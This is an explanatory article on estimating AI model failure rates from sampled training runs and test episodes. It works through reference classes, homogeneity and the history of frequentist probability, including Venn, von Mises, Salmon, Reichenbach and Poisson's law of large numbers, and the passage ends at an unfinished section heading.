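# Estimating AI failure rates from sampled model instances: reference classes, homogeneity and exchangeability

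## What a failure rate from sampled instances is

A failure rate is the share of trials in which a system does something it should not do. For an AI model, a trial is usually an episode, which is one bounded use of the model that a grader scores as failure or no failure. For example, the model might answer a question or use software tools to complete a task, and the grader checks whether it gave away a password or deleted a file without permission. Assessors cannot test every episode that will occur, or every version of a model that a developer could train, so they test a sample of instances and count the failures. An instance is whatever unit they sample, either a separately trained model or one running copy of a model in a particular context.

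Suppose a developer has a recipe, meaning a base model, training data and a training procedure, with everything specified except the random seed (the number from which the training software generates its random choices). The developer executes the recipe ten times, each time with a different seed. Each execution is a run and produces one set of weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. An assessor then tests each run on 300 fresh tasks, using different tasks for each run, with one attempt per task and the same settings throughout. Each attempt is an episode, and 30 of the 3,000 episodes fail.

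| Runs | Episodes | Failures | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 300 | 27 | 9% |
| Three runs, each | 300 | 1 | 0.33% |
| Six runs, each | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| All ten together | 3,000 | 30 | 1% |

### The calculation most people would make

Most people would divide 30 failures by 3,000 trials, get 1%, and add a margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide to language model tests, gives the usual formula for the standard error when each outcome is either 0 or 1. It is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of trials. Here the standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99/3,000), or about 0.18 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 0.64% to 1.36%. This symmetrical interval is a little inaccurate when failures are rare. The Wilson interval, a common refinement, runs from 0.70% to 1.42%. So the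 assessor reports a failure rate of 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 1.4%.

The 95% means that if the assessor repeated the exercise many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true probability of failure. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 0.7% and 1.4%. A claim of that kind requires a Bayesian credible interval, and to compute one the assessor must first say how likely the various rates seemed before the test.

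The formula assumes that every episode has the same probability of failure and that the outcome of one episode does not affect the probability of failure in another. Statisticians call such trials independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Repeated tosses of one coin are the standard example.

The invented episodes do not fit that pattern. If each episode failed independently with probability 1%, a run of 300 would have three failures on average, and only about one run in twenty would have none. Six of the ten runs have none. The chance of a given run having 27 or more failures is below one in a quadrillion.

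The formula still holds when tasks differ in difficulty, provided each task is drawn at random and used once. Suppose the model has a 2% chance of failing each task in one half of the pool and never fails a task in the other half. Each draw then has a 1% chance of failure, and the total count behaves as the formula requires. The same would hold for differences between runs if every episode had its own run, with 3,000 seeds and one episode each. But here 300 episodes share each run, so several failures in a run are a reason to expect more in that run. Intervals for clustered data account for this and are typically wider.

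The simple interval is a fair guide to what would happen if we repeated the exercise with new tasks for the same ten runs. The total would land near 30 again, because the bad run would still be among them. The interval is a poor guide if we repeat the exercise with ten new seeds, because they might produce no bad runs, or three.

### The levels at which instances differ

Two episodes can differ in the recipe, the run, the prompt, the task or the wording of the response. Some of these differences arise by chance, and people choose the others.

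The developer chose the recipe, which consists of the base model, the data and the procedure. Changing any of these gives a new recipe, not another draw from the old one.

Runs of one recipe differ by chance because each uses a different random seed. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Together with existing runs, this gave ten seeds per size. The seed changed the initial weights and the make-up of the training batches, while code, data and hyperparameters (the settings of the training procedure) stayed the same. Average accuracy was similar across seeds except in two of the fifty runs, both of which also had sudden spikes in training loss. However, runs of the same size agreed only moderately on which answer to pick for individual questions. These are small models tested on multiple-choice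 questions, so the results are weak evidence about how often a large model misbehaves, but they show that one recipe can produce mostly similar runs and a few odd ones.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, an early Google language model, 25 times. They distinguished claims about an "artifact", the one model somebody tested, from claims about the "procedure" that made it. They also treated pre-training and fine-tuning as separate sources of chance, each with its own seed. A developer who repeatedly fine-tunes one finished base model varies only the fine-tuning seed, so all the runs share any chance effects from pre-training.

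The configuration includes the instructions a copy receives, the form of the prompt and the sampling settings. Evaluators normally fix these in a protocol. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of government evaluators, lists what a protocol settles: which items to include, how to format prompts, how to query the model and how to score the output. A fixed configuration contributes no randomness, and the result holds for that configuration.

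An assessor can instead draw several wordings of a prompt from a larger stock, which makes wording another source of random variation. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), error from sampled items, sampled wordings and repeated answers shrinks as the assessor collects more of each. Collecting more data under the same design does not reduce error from the choice of temperature, model or scoring method, so the assessor has to vary the design or report separately how much the result depends on it.

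How much the configuration matters depends on what one measures. Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, had models produce creative ideas repeatedly and divided up the variance in the results. For originality, prompts accounted for 36% of the variance, the choice of model for 41% and repeated sampling from the same model for 11%. For fluency, the shares were 4%, 51% and 34%. We have no reason to expect either split to hold for failures. But they also warn that an assessor who takes only one response per prompt will attribute some of the sampling noise to the prompt or the model, and that applies to failures too. For this reason, *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how rewording affects scores, treats its estimate of the prompt's share as an upper bound.

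Miller treats the questions in a test as random draws from a "super-population" of questions that nobody has written down. Assessors don't need that idea if they only want to measure performance on the test itself. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards institute, separates benchmark accuracy, which concerns the fixed questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. A clear difference between two models on the benchmark may therefore be unclear for similar questions in general.

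The sampled response comes last. A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text and software draws from them, so the same weights can pass a task on one run and fail it on another. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) sent each of several thousand requests to GPT-5.2 five times, for 18,000 calls in all. Answers to identical requests varied at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and OpenAI's interface offered no way to fix the random seed.

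*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variance of a score into the variance between questions and the average variance between answers to one question. Miller works through an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. A single score then has a variance of 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from the question and 1/6 from the answer. Asking every question twice cuts the variance of the average by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repetition can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance from the choice of questions remains. Wang points out that retraining the model and testing each version on the same questions does not reveal that remaining variance.

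Tests with the same average score can differ in how much of the variation is between questions and how much is between answers to the same question. The models that NIST tested scored about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. They tended to get a given table problem consistently right or consistently wrong, while on the arguments more of the variation was between answers to the same question. The invented test cannot separate these two kinds of variation, because each task got only one response. A failure on it may come from a task the model always fails or from one it usually gets right.

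Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove chance variation between answers, unless zero is the setting of interest. In one of his examples, the change raises the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4, so the assessor is no longer measuring performance at the original setting. The effect can be worse when measuring failures. If a model gives a harmful one-word answer one time in ten and the safe answer otherwise, it gives the safe answer every time at temperature zero. The test then shows no failures, though users at the ordinary setting still encounter them.

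### Frequency, probability and reference class

So far, 1% has meant both the observed frequency of failure, 30 in 3,000 episodes, and the probability of failure in episodes that nobody has observed. The frequency is true regardless of assumptions, but people nearly always want the probability. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. The chapter says that almost nobody cares about those 500 questions, and that evaluators report the score because they expect it to generalize. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, calls a test result "a noisy estimate of an underlying population quantity".

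The episodes the assessor observed are the sample, and the population is the larger set the assessor wants to know about. Some populations consist of existing things, such as the voters on an electoral roll. Others are hypothetical. Only ten runs of the invented recipe exist, but the population is every run the recipe would produce if the developer kept changing the seed. That population is easy to sample because a computer can pick seeds at random. Tasks are harder to sample because there is usually no list of all the tasks users will bring.

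Scholars still disagree about what a probability is. Frequentists define it as the frequency an outcome would approach if a trial were repeated endlessly. On the subjective view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, it is a person's degree of belief, which Bruno de Finetti measured by the price at which the person would trade a bet. The two views often give an assessor the same number. The encyclopedia cites Frank Ramsey, who asked how strongly someone who habitually takes yellow toadstools to be unwholesome should believe it of the next one. He answered that the best degree of belief will in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

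Ramsey could answer because he had specified yellow toadstools as his reference class, the set of cases in which one counts the frequency. If he had counted the toadstools in one particular wood, or all fungi, he might have got a different number. An episode also belongs to more than one class, and each class has its own correct failure frequency. An episode from the bad run belongs to the class of all 3,000 episodes, of which 1% failed, and to the class of that run's 300 episodes, of which 9% failed. An episode from any other run belongs to the same 3,000 and to the class of the 2,700 episodes outside the bad run, of which three failed, or 0.11%.

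### Three questions about one data set

An assessor who reports "1%" could be answering any of three questions.

**What is the average failure rate of the recipe?** A developer choosing between two training methods would ask this question about the procedure. Sellam and colleagues define the quantity as the average of L(s) over all the seeds one might draw, where L(s) is the expected score (here, the failure rate) of the model that comes from seed s. They estimate such an average with the mean over the seeds they have. In the invented data that mean is 1%, the same as the rate from pooling the episodes, because every run had 300 episodes.

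**What is the failure rate of the run that will be shipped?** Users will interact with one set of weights, so the quantity is L(s) for a single, known s. Suppose the developer ships one of the six runs that had no failures. There are 300 episodes from that run and 2,700 from the other runs, including the one that failed 27 times. How much the other runs should count toward the estimate depends on how far the runs are interchangeable (statisticians say "exchangeable").

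If the developer retrains with an eleventh seed, the new run's failure rate will depend on chance, whereas the recipe's average rate is fixed, though unknown. Suppose every run of one recipe fails in 1% of episodes, while in another recipe one run in ten fails in 10% of episodes and the rest never fail. Both recipes average 1%. The next run of the first recipe will fail in 1% of episodes, but the next run of the second has a 90% chance of never failing and a 10% chance of failing in 10% of episodes.

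## Choosing the population the rate describes

The assessor's three questions have different answers because each concerns a different population. The pooled figure of 1% mixes one bad run with nine that hardly failed. Some writers on probability would not call it a probability, because they require the reference class to be homogeneous, meaning that no relevant property divides it into parts with different failure rates.

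That demand is too strong for a rate that describes a population, but it is reasonable when someone wants to use the rate as the probability that one particular episode will fail.

### Frequencies in a mixed population

In *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, John Venn based probability on what he called a series, a long succession of cases that share some attributes. A further attribute appears in only some of the cases, in a proportion that becomes steadier as cases accumulate. One of his examples is that two in three newborn children die before the age of 63. The proportion settles near two thirds in a large number of children, but it need not be exactly twenty in any given thirty.

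Venn stressed that as trials accumulate, the proportion settles while the raw differences grow. In ten tosses of a coin, the chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by six or more is about 11%. In a thousand tosses it is about 87%, although the share of heads will nearly always be closer to one half.

Venn's account does not require the members of a series to be alike in other respects, and he spoke of lives taken from a "mixed crowd". In the invented test, the episodes all come from one recipe, and failure is the attribute that only some of them have. The count of 30 in 3,000 is correct however much the runs differ. If the developer kept drawing seeds at random, the proportion would also settle, by the law of large numbers, though perhaps slowly. If the bad run came first, the observed rate would be 9% after 300 episodes, about 4.5% after 600 and 1% only after all ten runs.

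Venn warned that statistics can be too extensive. The average length of life in England was perhaps forty years when he wrote, and he thought it had been much shorter some centuries earlier. An average over all those centuries would rest on more lives but describe the England of his day less well. An assessor who adds episodes from last year's recipe to this year's makes the same trade-off. Venn thought nearly all natural proportions eventually drift, and he allowed strict inference only where they do not, as in games of chance.

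The mathematician Richard von Mises replaced the series with a stricter object, the collective. *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes* (Salmon, 1977) sets out von Mises's two conditions. A collective is an infinite sequence in which the relative frequency of an attribute approaches a limit, p. The frequency must also approach p in every subsequence that a place selection picks out. A place selection is a rule that includes or excludes each case without looking at whether that case has the attribute. It may use the case's position (every third toss) or earlier outcomes (every toss that follows two tails). If a rule picked out a subsequence with a different limit, a gambler could use it to win.

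Suppose the invented test went on forever in blocks of 300 episodes per run, with the same mix of runs, and we selected every episode that comes right after a failure. Most failures occur in bad runs, so most of the selected episodes belong to bad runs, and about 8% of them fail. The sequence is therefore not a collective. If we shuffle the same episodes thoroughly, a failure no longer helps predict which run the next episode comes from, and 1% of the selected episodes fail. The shuffled sequence meets both of von Mises's conditions with the bad runs still in it, because the second condition excludes patterns in the order of outcomes, and a mixed population in random order has none.

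No sequence could meet the condition as he first stated it, because some list of positions always happens to pick out exactly the failures, and the failure rate in that selection is 100%. Salmon recounts two repairs. Abraham Wald admitted only rules that people can formulate in a given language, which made the definition depend on the language. Alonzo Church admitted only rules that a computer could in principle carry out, and Salmon preferred this version because it doesn't depend on the choice of language.

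Von Mises held that the probability of death belongs to a collective, such as a large class of insured people, and has no meaning for one person. On his view, the probability of failure in the shuffled sequence can be 1%, but no single episode in it has a probability of failing.

### What homogeneity adds

Salmon was trying to define what makes a good statistical explanation of an individual event, so he needed a condition on what the reference class contains as well as on the order of its members.

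Let A be the reference class, B the attribute, and C₁, C₂ and so on the properties that divide A into parts. In current notation, the partition is relevant if

P(B | A and Cᵢ) ≠ P(B | A)

for at least one i. The class is homogeneous with respect to B if it has no relevant partition. Salmon calls it objectively homogeneous to stress that no such partition exists even in principle, whether or not anyone could find it.

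If any property could be used to divide a class, a class would be homogeneous only if every case or no case in it had the attribute. Anyone could divide episodes into those that fail and those that do not, and get failure rates of 100% and 0%. Salmon therefore admits only properties of events that come before the case in question, and the earlier event must keep its classification even if the case, or anything after it, had never happened. This excludes classifications that depend on later reports. In one of his examples, someone classifies each issue of a town's newspaper by whether the issue two days later reports a fatal accident. This would "predict" accidents very well, but only because the later issue records them. Properties read from a grader's log are excluded for the same reason. A training seed is admissible because the developer sets it before any episode begins.

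Salmon's definition requires that the sequence of outcomes be mathematically random, roughly in Church's sense, and that the probability stay the same under every admissible selection of this kind. In his example, which closely resembles the invented test, an expert and a beginner shoot at one target in irregular order. The bull's-eyes form a random sequence, so a shot's position in the order doesn't help predict whether it hits, but the expert hits far more often. The class of all shots is therefore not homogeneous. The class of all episodes is not homogeneous either, shuffled or not, if the bad run really is worse than the others.

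Runs with the same probability of failure can have different observed rates. The observed rates here are 9%, 0.33% and 0%, but the data support dividing the runs into only two kinds. If the nine better runs all had the same probability of failure, their three failures would fall in three different runs 69% of the time. The gap between 0.33% and 0% is therefore no evidence of a difference between those runs, while the gap between either rate and 9% is overwhelming evidence of one. More generally, Roth and Tolbert (2025) point out in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* that no finite set of data can confirm that a class meets Salmon's condition, because the condition covers every possible partition.

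Moving to a smaller class would not meet Salmon's condition either. The 300 episodes of the bad run involve different tasks, some probably harder than others. Even repeated attempts at one task could be divided further. The software that picks a model's words normally uses pseudo-random numbers, which a fixed calculation produces from a starting value. If the computer repeats its arithmetic exactly, the weights, the task and the starting value determine the response before the episode begins. In principle, one could sort the attempts in advance into those certain to fail and those certain to pass. Salmon accepted this consequence for coins, since the state of a coin just before it lands determines which way it will fall. His best candidate for a truly homogeneous class was a collection of uranium-238 atoms, and he said nobody knows for sure whether such classes exist.

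Salmon wanted to give a clear meaning to the claim that some physical laws are irreducibly statistical, and for that purpose it doesn't matter that only atoms might meet his standard. Applied to failure rates, the same standard would rule out almost every rate that anyone has measured.

The statistician Ronald Fisher set a weaker requirement in the 1950s. He allowed someone to apply a known frequency to a single case if the case belongs to the reference set and no subset with a different frequency is recognisable. Whether a subset is recognisable depends on what the person can tell apart. Before the test, nobody can recognise the bad run, because the ten runs are known only by their seeds. If someone already knew that the ten runs would fail in 1% of episodes overall, 1% would be the right probability for an episode from any of them. After the test, the assessor knows which run is bad, so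 1% is no longer right for an episode from that run or from the others. It is still right for a customer whose request goes to one of the ten at random and who cannot tell which.

Salmon objected to definitions of this type because they make homogeneity depend on what somebody knows at a given moment, which he called "highly ephemeral". That dependence is an advantage for an assessor, because the assessor learned something that ought to change the forecast even though the bad run did not change during the test.

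### From the population to one episode

If the ten runs share a million episodes equally and keep failing at the observed rates, about 10,000 episodes will fail, roughly 9,000 of them in the bad run. Estimating only the total doesn't require a homogeneous class, because a million times the average rate of 1% gives the same answer however the failures are divided among the runs.

Suppose an insurer charges $1 per episode and pays $100 for each failure. If customers insure all the episodes, the insurer breaks even. A customer who can recognise the bad run will insure only its episodes, and the insurer will pay out $9 on average for each dollar of premium. The 1% frequency is still correct for the episodes as a whole, but a premium based on it is too low for episodes that the customer knows come from the bad run. Fisher's condition, that no customer can identify a subset with a different rate,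 is enough to protect the insurer, so the insurer doesn't need Salmon's.

Hans Reichenbach, another frequentist, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* restates this rule as two principles. First, if a case belongs to a class with a known frequency, that is a reason to use the frequency as the case's probability. Second, that reason no longer holds if the case also belongs to a subclass known to have a different frequency. For example, if 5% of dogs have fleas, 5% is a fair estimate of the chance that a neighbour's dog has them, unless we know that the dog is a dachshund and have a different, reliable figure for dachshunds.

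For an episode from the bad run, the rule gives 9%. For an episode from a run with no failures, the narrowest class has an observed rate of 0%, but a run with a true rate of 0.11% would also show no failures in 300 episodes about 72% of the time. The 0% is therefore not yet reliable, and the assessor has to use a broader class, the nine better runs together, whose rate is 0.11%.

The assessor formed the class of nine runs by removing the worst of the ten after seeing the results. This is defensible when estimating the failure rate for another episode from one of those nine, since the assessor knows the episode will not come from the bad run. A new seed might produce another bad run, so the class for a new seed has to include all ten.

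Taken literally, Reichenbach's rule also leads to absurd classes. The narrowest class contains only the episode in question, and its rate is either 0% or 100%, but nobody knows which. According to Thorn, Henry Kyburg responded by stating frequencies as ranges. The one-member class then has a range of 0% to 100%, which is too vague to replace a more precise figure from a broader class. The rule also allows artificial classes, such as Thorn's example of one dog, Flint, together with all the dachshunds that died before the age of twelve. An assessor could similarly group the next episode with the 27 failures of the bad run. Most theories exclude such classes without defining them, and Thorn tries to fill this gap with criteria for a relevant statistic. An assessor can avoid most of these problems by defining the classes before the grader scores anything, using facts such as the seed, the type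 of task and the prompt.

### Whether other accounts of probability escape

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the main rivals to frequentism also face versions of this problem, so giving up frequentism would not avoid it.

On the classical account, probability is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones, so it depends on how one lists the cases. For two coin tosses, the probability of two heads is 1/3 if the cases are the possible numbers of heads (none, one or two) and 1/4 if they are the four possible sequences. On the logical account, probability measures how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis, so the probability of failure given that an episode comes from the recipe differs from the probability given that it comes from the bad run. Propensity theorists treat probability as the tendency of a physical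 set-up to produce an outcome, so they have to say whether the set-up is the training procedure with a fresh seed or one finished set of weights.

Subjectivists who accept any consistent set of beliefs avoid the reference class problem, since a person can simply have a degree of belief of 4% that an episode will fail. Hájek objects that such an account no longer explains why probabilities should guide anybody's decisions. Many subjectivists add a rule that beliefs should follow known frequencies, but then they too must specify the class in which the frequency is measured.

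Hájek's remedy is to treat conditional probability as basic, whereas textbooks usually start from unconditional probabilities and define the probability of A given B as P(A and B)/P(B). On his view, "the probability that this episode fails" is incomplete, like "the distance to Paris". The probability of failure is 1% given only that the episode comes from one of the ten runs, and 9% given that it comes from the bad one. These statements do not conflict, and neither number is the episode's real probability.

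This settles what the numbers mean but not which of them an assessor should act on, and Hájek concedes that this practical problem remains. Philosophers of medicine have had a similar dispute about patients. Jonathan Fuller proposed reading medical probabilities as degrees of belief about the individual patient. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that the proposal mistakes the real issue and so does not solve it.

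### Episodes that belong to overlapping classes

Reichenbach's rule works when one class lies inside another, but not when two classes overlap and nobody has data on the overlap. Roth and Tolbert borrow the example of Alfred, who attended a rodeo where 990 of the 1,000 spectators had not paid. Ten of the spectators were boy scouts, of whom nine had paid, and three were Canadians, of whom two had paid. Alfred was the only Canadian boy scout there. The probability that he did not pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether he is classed as a spectator, a boy scout or a Canadian. Reichenbach advised giving no probability in such a case and collecting more data.

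The same gap can arise in a test of a model. Suppose the three failures outside the bad run all came from a batch of 20 file-deletion tasks, a failure rate of 15%, and the bad run received no such task. The assessor wants the probability that the bad run will fail at a file-deletion task, but has only the run's 9% failure rate and the 15% rate for that type of task.

Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, proposes a way to combine them. Take every pair made up of one case from each class. Keep the pairs in which both cases fail or neither does, and work out the share in which both fail. With class rates of r₁ and r₂, the share is

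r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)).

If an episode belongs to both classes, the pair made of that episode and itself is always among the pairs that remain. Thorn argues that this set of pairs is more specific than either class, so its rate takes priority. Rates of 60% and 40% combine to 50%, and rates of 60% and 70% combine to 78%. He considers the second result reasonable because two signs that something is likely should together make it more likely than either does alone.

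For rates below one half, however, the same arithmetic pushes the answer down, because Thorn's formula treats 50% as the neutral rate. Combining 9% and 15% gives 1.7%. Both rates are above the recipe's average of 1%, so it is hard to believe that the combination is much safer than either alone.

John Pollock's formula, which Thorn discusses and rejects, estimates the rate as vw(1 − u)/(u(1 − v − w) + vw), where v and w are the rates of the two classes and u is a background rate. With v and w at 9% and 15% and u at 1%, it gives 63%. Thorn objects that Pollock takes u from the set of all objects, in which nearly every attribute is extremely rare, and so gets strange results. This objection is weaker if u is the recipe's own failure rate. But 63% is still a guess, because the formula assumes that the run and the type of task multiply the odds of failure independently. If they were instead separate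 causes, either of which could produce a failure, the rate would be about 23%. Kyburg and Choh Man Teng would conclude only that it lies between 9% and 15%.

The two figures alone settle little, since they leave a range from 1.7% to 63%. Reichenbach's advice suits AI testing better than the rodeo case, because the assessor can give the bad run a few hundred deletion tasks and count the failures.

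Roth and Tolbert study predictions about many cases and leave the single case unsolved. Suppose a predictor assigns each episode a probability of failure. They call it ε-consistent with a class if its average prediction in that class is within ε of the actual failure rate there. It is multicalibrated for a collection of classes, which may overlap, if it is ε-consistent with all of them. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 and showed how to build such a predictor from any starting point.

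A predictor that gives every episode in the invented test a 1% probability of failure is exactly right for the 3,000 episodes as a whole but eight percentage points too low for the bad run. Raising its predictions for that run to 9% lowers the average squared difference between prediction and outcome (with a failure counted as 1) from 0.0099 to about 0.0093. The reduction is the run's share of episodes times the square of the gap, 0.1 × 0.08². One then checks the next class, such as deletion tasks, and corrects again where necessary. Every correction lowers the squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so the process ends.

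Two predictors might pass every check and still disagree, perhaps because one relies on the run and the other on the type of task. Roth and Tolbert's procedure takes the episodes on which they differ by more than ε and splits them into two groups by which prediction is higher. In each group the two average predictions are more than ε apart, so the actual failure rate must be more than ε/2 away from at least one of them. Measuring that rate shows which predictor is wrong and how to correct it. After enough rounds the two agree closely on nearly all episodes, so an assessor can never be left with two equally good predictors that disagree widely.

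The proposal's data requirements limit its use for rare failures. Roth and Tolbert estimate that, ignoring constant factors, it takes about 34,000 samples for two predictors to agree to within five percentage points on 95% of cases. A five-point margin is useless when the failure rate is 1%. By their scaling, agreement to within half a point would take about 34 million samples, even starting from a squared error of 0.01, a tenth of the value in their example. An assessor can still adopt the simpler habit of checking a stated rate against several classes, including overlapping ones, provided each has enough episodes.

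### Writing down the claim

The assessor chooses the reference class and so has to state it. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) argues from software engineering that a failure probability describes a system in a particular use. Two people can run the same program and see different failure rates because one of them more often enters inputs that trigger a fault. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user could expect GPT-4o to score about 87% if nine in ten of their questions resembled the first set, and about 59% with the opposite mix.

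A test designed to provoke failures samples yet another population. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each appeared, on average, once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth of the 0.2 prevented by removing a single fault that appears every five years. Similarly, a long list of ways to make a model misbehave helps the people who repair it but doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use.

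Each part of Zhao's example claim removes a different ambiguity. The claim concerns a customer-support model that answers questions about bills. It covers customers with a stated pattern of requests, one version of the service and one conversation about a billing dispute. The company accepts the service only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5%.

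A claim about a failure rate specifies which customers it covers and how often they make each kind of request. Estimating those frequencies is a matter for deployment.

A failure rate per conversation can differ a good deal from a rate per message. A conversation starts with a new request and ends with an answer, a transfer to a person, the customer giving up, or a fixed limit on length.

Zhao defines a failure as materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details or a false report that the service has resolved the dispute. Awkward phrasing does not count. The claim about the failure rate must also specify the scoring rules and the judge, since a new judge can change the measured rate even if the service stays the same.

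The conditions that define the population include the model, the settings that a test protocol fixes, the documents that the service can look up, and any filters. Small differences in conditions can matter. In one study that Zhao cites, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

Zhao then supposes that a test yields an estimate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9%. The company should not accept the service, even though the test has not shown that the true rate exceeds 2.5%. Zhao presents the scheme as a research agenda that nobody has yet validated. He also distinguishes reliability from security. An attacker chooses inputs to cause a failure, so a low average rate among ordinary customers does not protect against attacks.

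Zhao's claim is about one fixed version of the service, so it corresponds to the question about the run the developer ships. A claim about the recipe must also specify how the developer picks seeds.

| | Claim about the recipe | Claim about the shipped run |
|---|---|---|
| Whose use | Users whose tasks resemble the test pool | The same users |
| Unit | One attempt at a new task by a run with a new random seed | One attempt at a new task by the shipped weights |
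| Failures | Outcomes that the written scoring rule lists | The same outcomes |
| Conditions | The tested prompt, tools and settings, with the recipe unchanged | The tested prompt, tools and settings, with the weights unchanged |
| Direct evidence | Ten runs, one of them bad | 300 episodes without a failure |

The 1% figure belongs in the recipe column. It is based on only ten seeds, and testing each run on another 300 tasks would not add any. More episodes would, however, add direct evidence about the shipped run.

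## Whether averages over unlike trials settle down

To estimate the recipe's average failure rate more precisely, the developer has to train more seeds, and some of the new runs may be as bad as the one that failed 27 times. One might doubt that the average will settle, because textbooks usually explain the law of large numbers with repeated tosses of one coin, and runs with different failure rates are more like tosses of different coins.

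Physicians and mathematicians argued in the nineteenth century about whether anyone could average unlike trials. The average usually settles down, but how much data that takes depends on how many of the trials share a cause.

### Patients too unlike to count together

In 1835 four members of the Paris Academy of Sciences reported on tables that the surgeon Jean Civiale had compiled for two treatments of bladder stones. Surgeons had cut the stone out in 5,715 operations, and 1,141 of the patients died, about 20%. In the newer treatment, which Civiale had pioneered, the surgeon crushes the stone and removes it through the urethra. Of the 257 patients treated this way, 6 died, about 2%.

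The four were a mathematician, a chemist, a surgeon and a physician. In *Statistical research on conditions caused by calculi* (Poisson, Dulong and colleagues, 1835), they praised Civiale but argued against calculating probabilities in medicine. Part of their argument was that nobody can work out from a mortality table when a particular patient, Pierre, will die, and that past frequencies are a valid guide only for someone who knows nothing else about the coming case. A physician at the bedside always knows more. More than a century later, Fisher's condition about recognisable subsets dealt with the same difficulty.

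The commissioners also doubted the frequencies themselves, because success depended on the surgeon's practice, the season, the climate, the size of the hospital and the patient's constitution. In some circumstances surgeons operated on many patients without losing one, and in others they lost almost all. The commissioners concluded that no law of probabilities could cover cases so hard to compare.

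Tröhler's *The French road to Gavarret's clinical application of probabilistic thinking Part 2* recounts an 1837 debate at the Royal Academy of Medicine over Pierre Louis's counting of patient outcomes. Louis, a Paris hospital pathologist, had counted outcomes in pneumonia and found that bloodletting did little good. Benigno Risueño d'Amador, a physician from Montpellier, spoke against him over seven sessions. He complained that Louis's groups were haphazard collections of patients and that no number could capture how patients vary over time. He also asked what would happen to the minority if doctors adopted whatever suited the majority.

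Statisticians met a similar objection when they tried to estimate a population from part of it. Pierre-Simon Laplace had made such an estimate for France in 1802, and about 25 years later Adolphe Quetelet planned one for the Low Countries. According to Kuusela's *Laplace* (2012), Baron de Keverberg objected that the population was too heterogeneous for any sample to represent it fully. Quetelet accepted the argument and lost interest in sampling.

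### Poisson's law and Bienaymé's denial

Siméon-Denis Poisson was the mathematician on the 1835 commission, but Tröhler reports that its objections did not convince him. Two years later he published what he called the law of large numbers. Jacob Bernoulli had already proved that the observed frequency approaches the probability when every trial has the same probability. Poisson claimed that averages also become stable when the probability varies from trial to trial.

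Heyde and Seneta (1977), in *Homogeneity and stability of statistical trials*, state the law in modern form. Let trial i have probability pᵢ of success, let X be the number of successes in n trials, and let p̄ be the average of the n probabilities. If the trials are independent, X/n − p̄ tends to zero in probability, which means that the chance of X/n and p̄ differing by more than any fixed positive amount approaches zero as n grows. Poisson supported the law with a heuristic argument, and Pafnuty Chebyshev gave a rigorous proof in 1846.

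Jules Bienaymé, a civil servant and statistician, told one of the Paris academies in 1855 that the law of large numbers does not exist. His paper, *Sur un principe que M. Poisson avait cru découvrir* (Bienaymé, 1855), starts from the fact that some averages need far more data than others to become steady, which Poisson had also wanted to explain. French courts convicted nearly the same share of defendants every year, though only seven or eight thousand people were accused. The ratio of boys to girls among newborns needed 10 or even 100 times as many cases to become equally steady.

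Bienaymé argued that Poisson's formulas could not account for this, because they gave the same small deviations as Bernoulli's. Whatever one was counting, the count would probably fall within 1,000 of its expected value in a million trials, and within 100 in 10,000 trials. The deviations were the same because Poisson let every cause operate at any trial, so the average chance could be treated as a constant chance. Bienaymé thought this too obvious to need proof.

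Historians disagree about how far this criticism holds. Heyde and Seneta call it invalid in *Bienaymé, Irénée-Jules* (2008), their entry in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography. In their version of the law, each trial has its own fixed probability, so the law covers trials that Bernoulli's theorem does not. If Poisson instead meant that a cause is drawn at random for each trial, Bienaymé was right that nothing new follows. Bienaymé could also cite a page where Poisson conceded that the average chance had the same role in his formula as the constant chance had in Bernoulli's.

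Bienaymé had his own explanation for averages that need unusually many observations to settle down. Suppose one cause governs three or four successive trials before chance picks another. The deviations can then be twice as large as Bernoulli's theorem implies, so an equally steady average would take four times as many observations. Heyde and Seneta credit him with this idea, the *durée des causes* or duration of causes, and say that nobody understood his reasoning until much later.

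### The variance of the average

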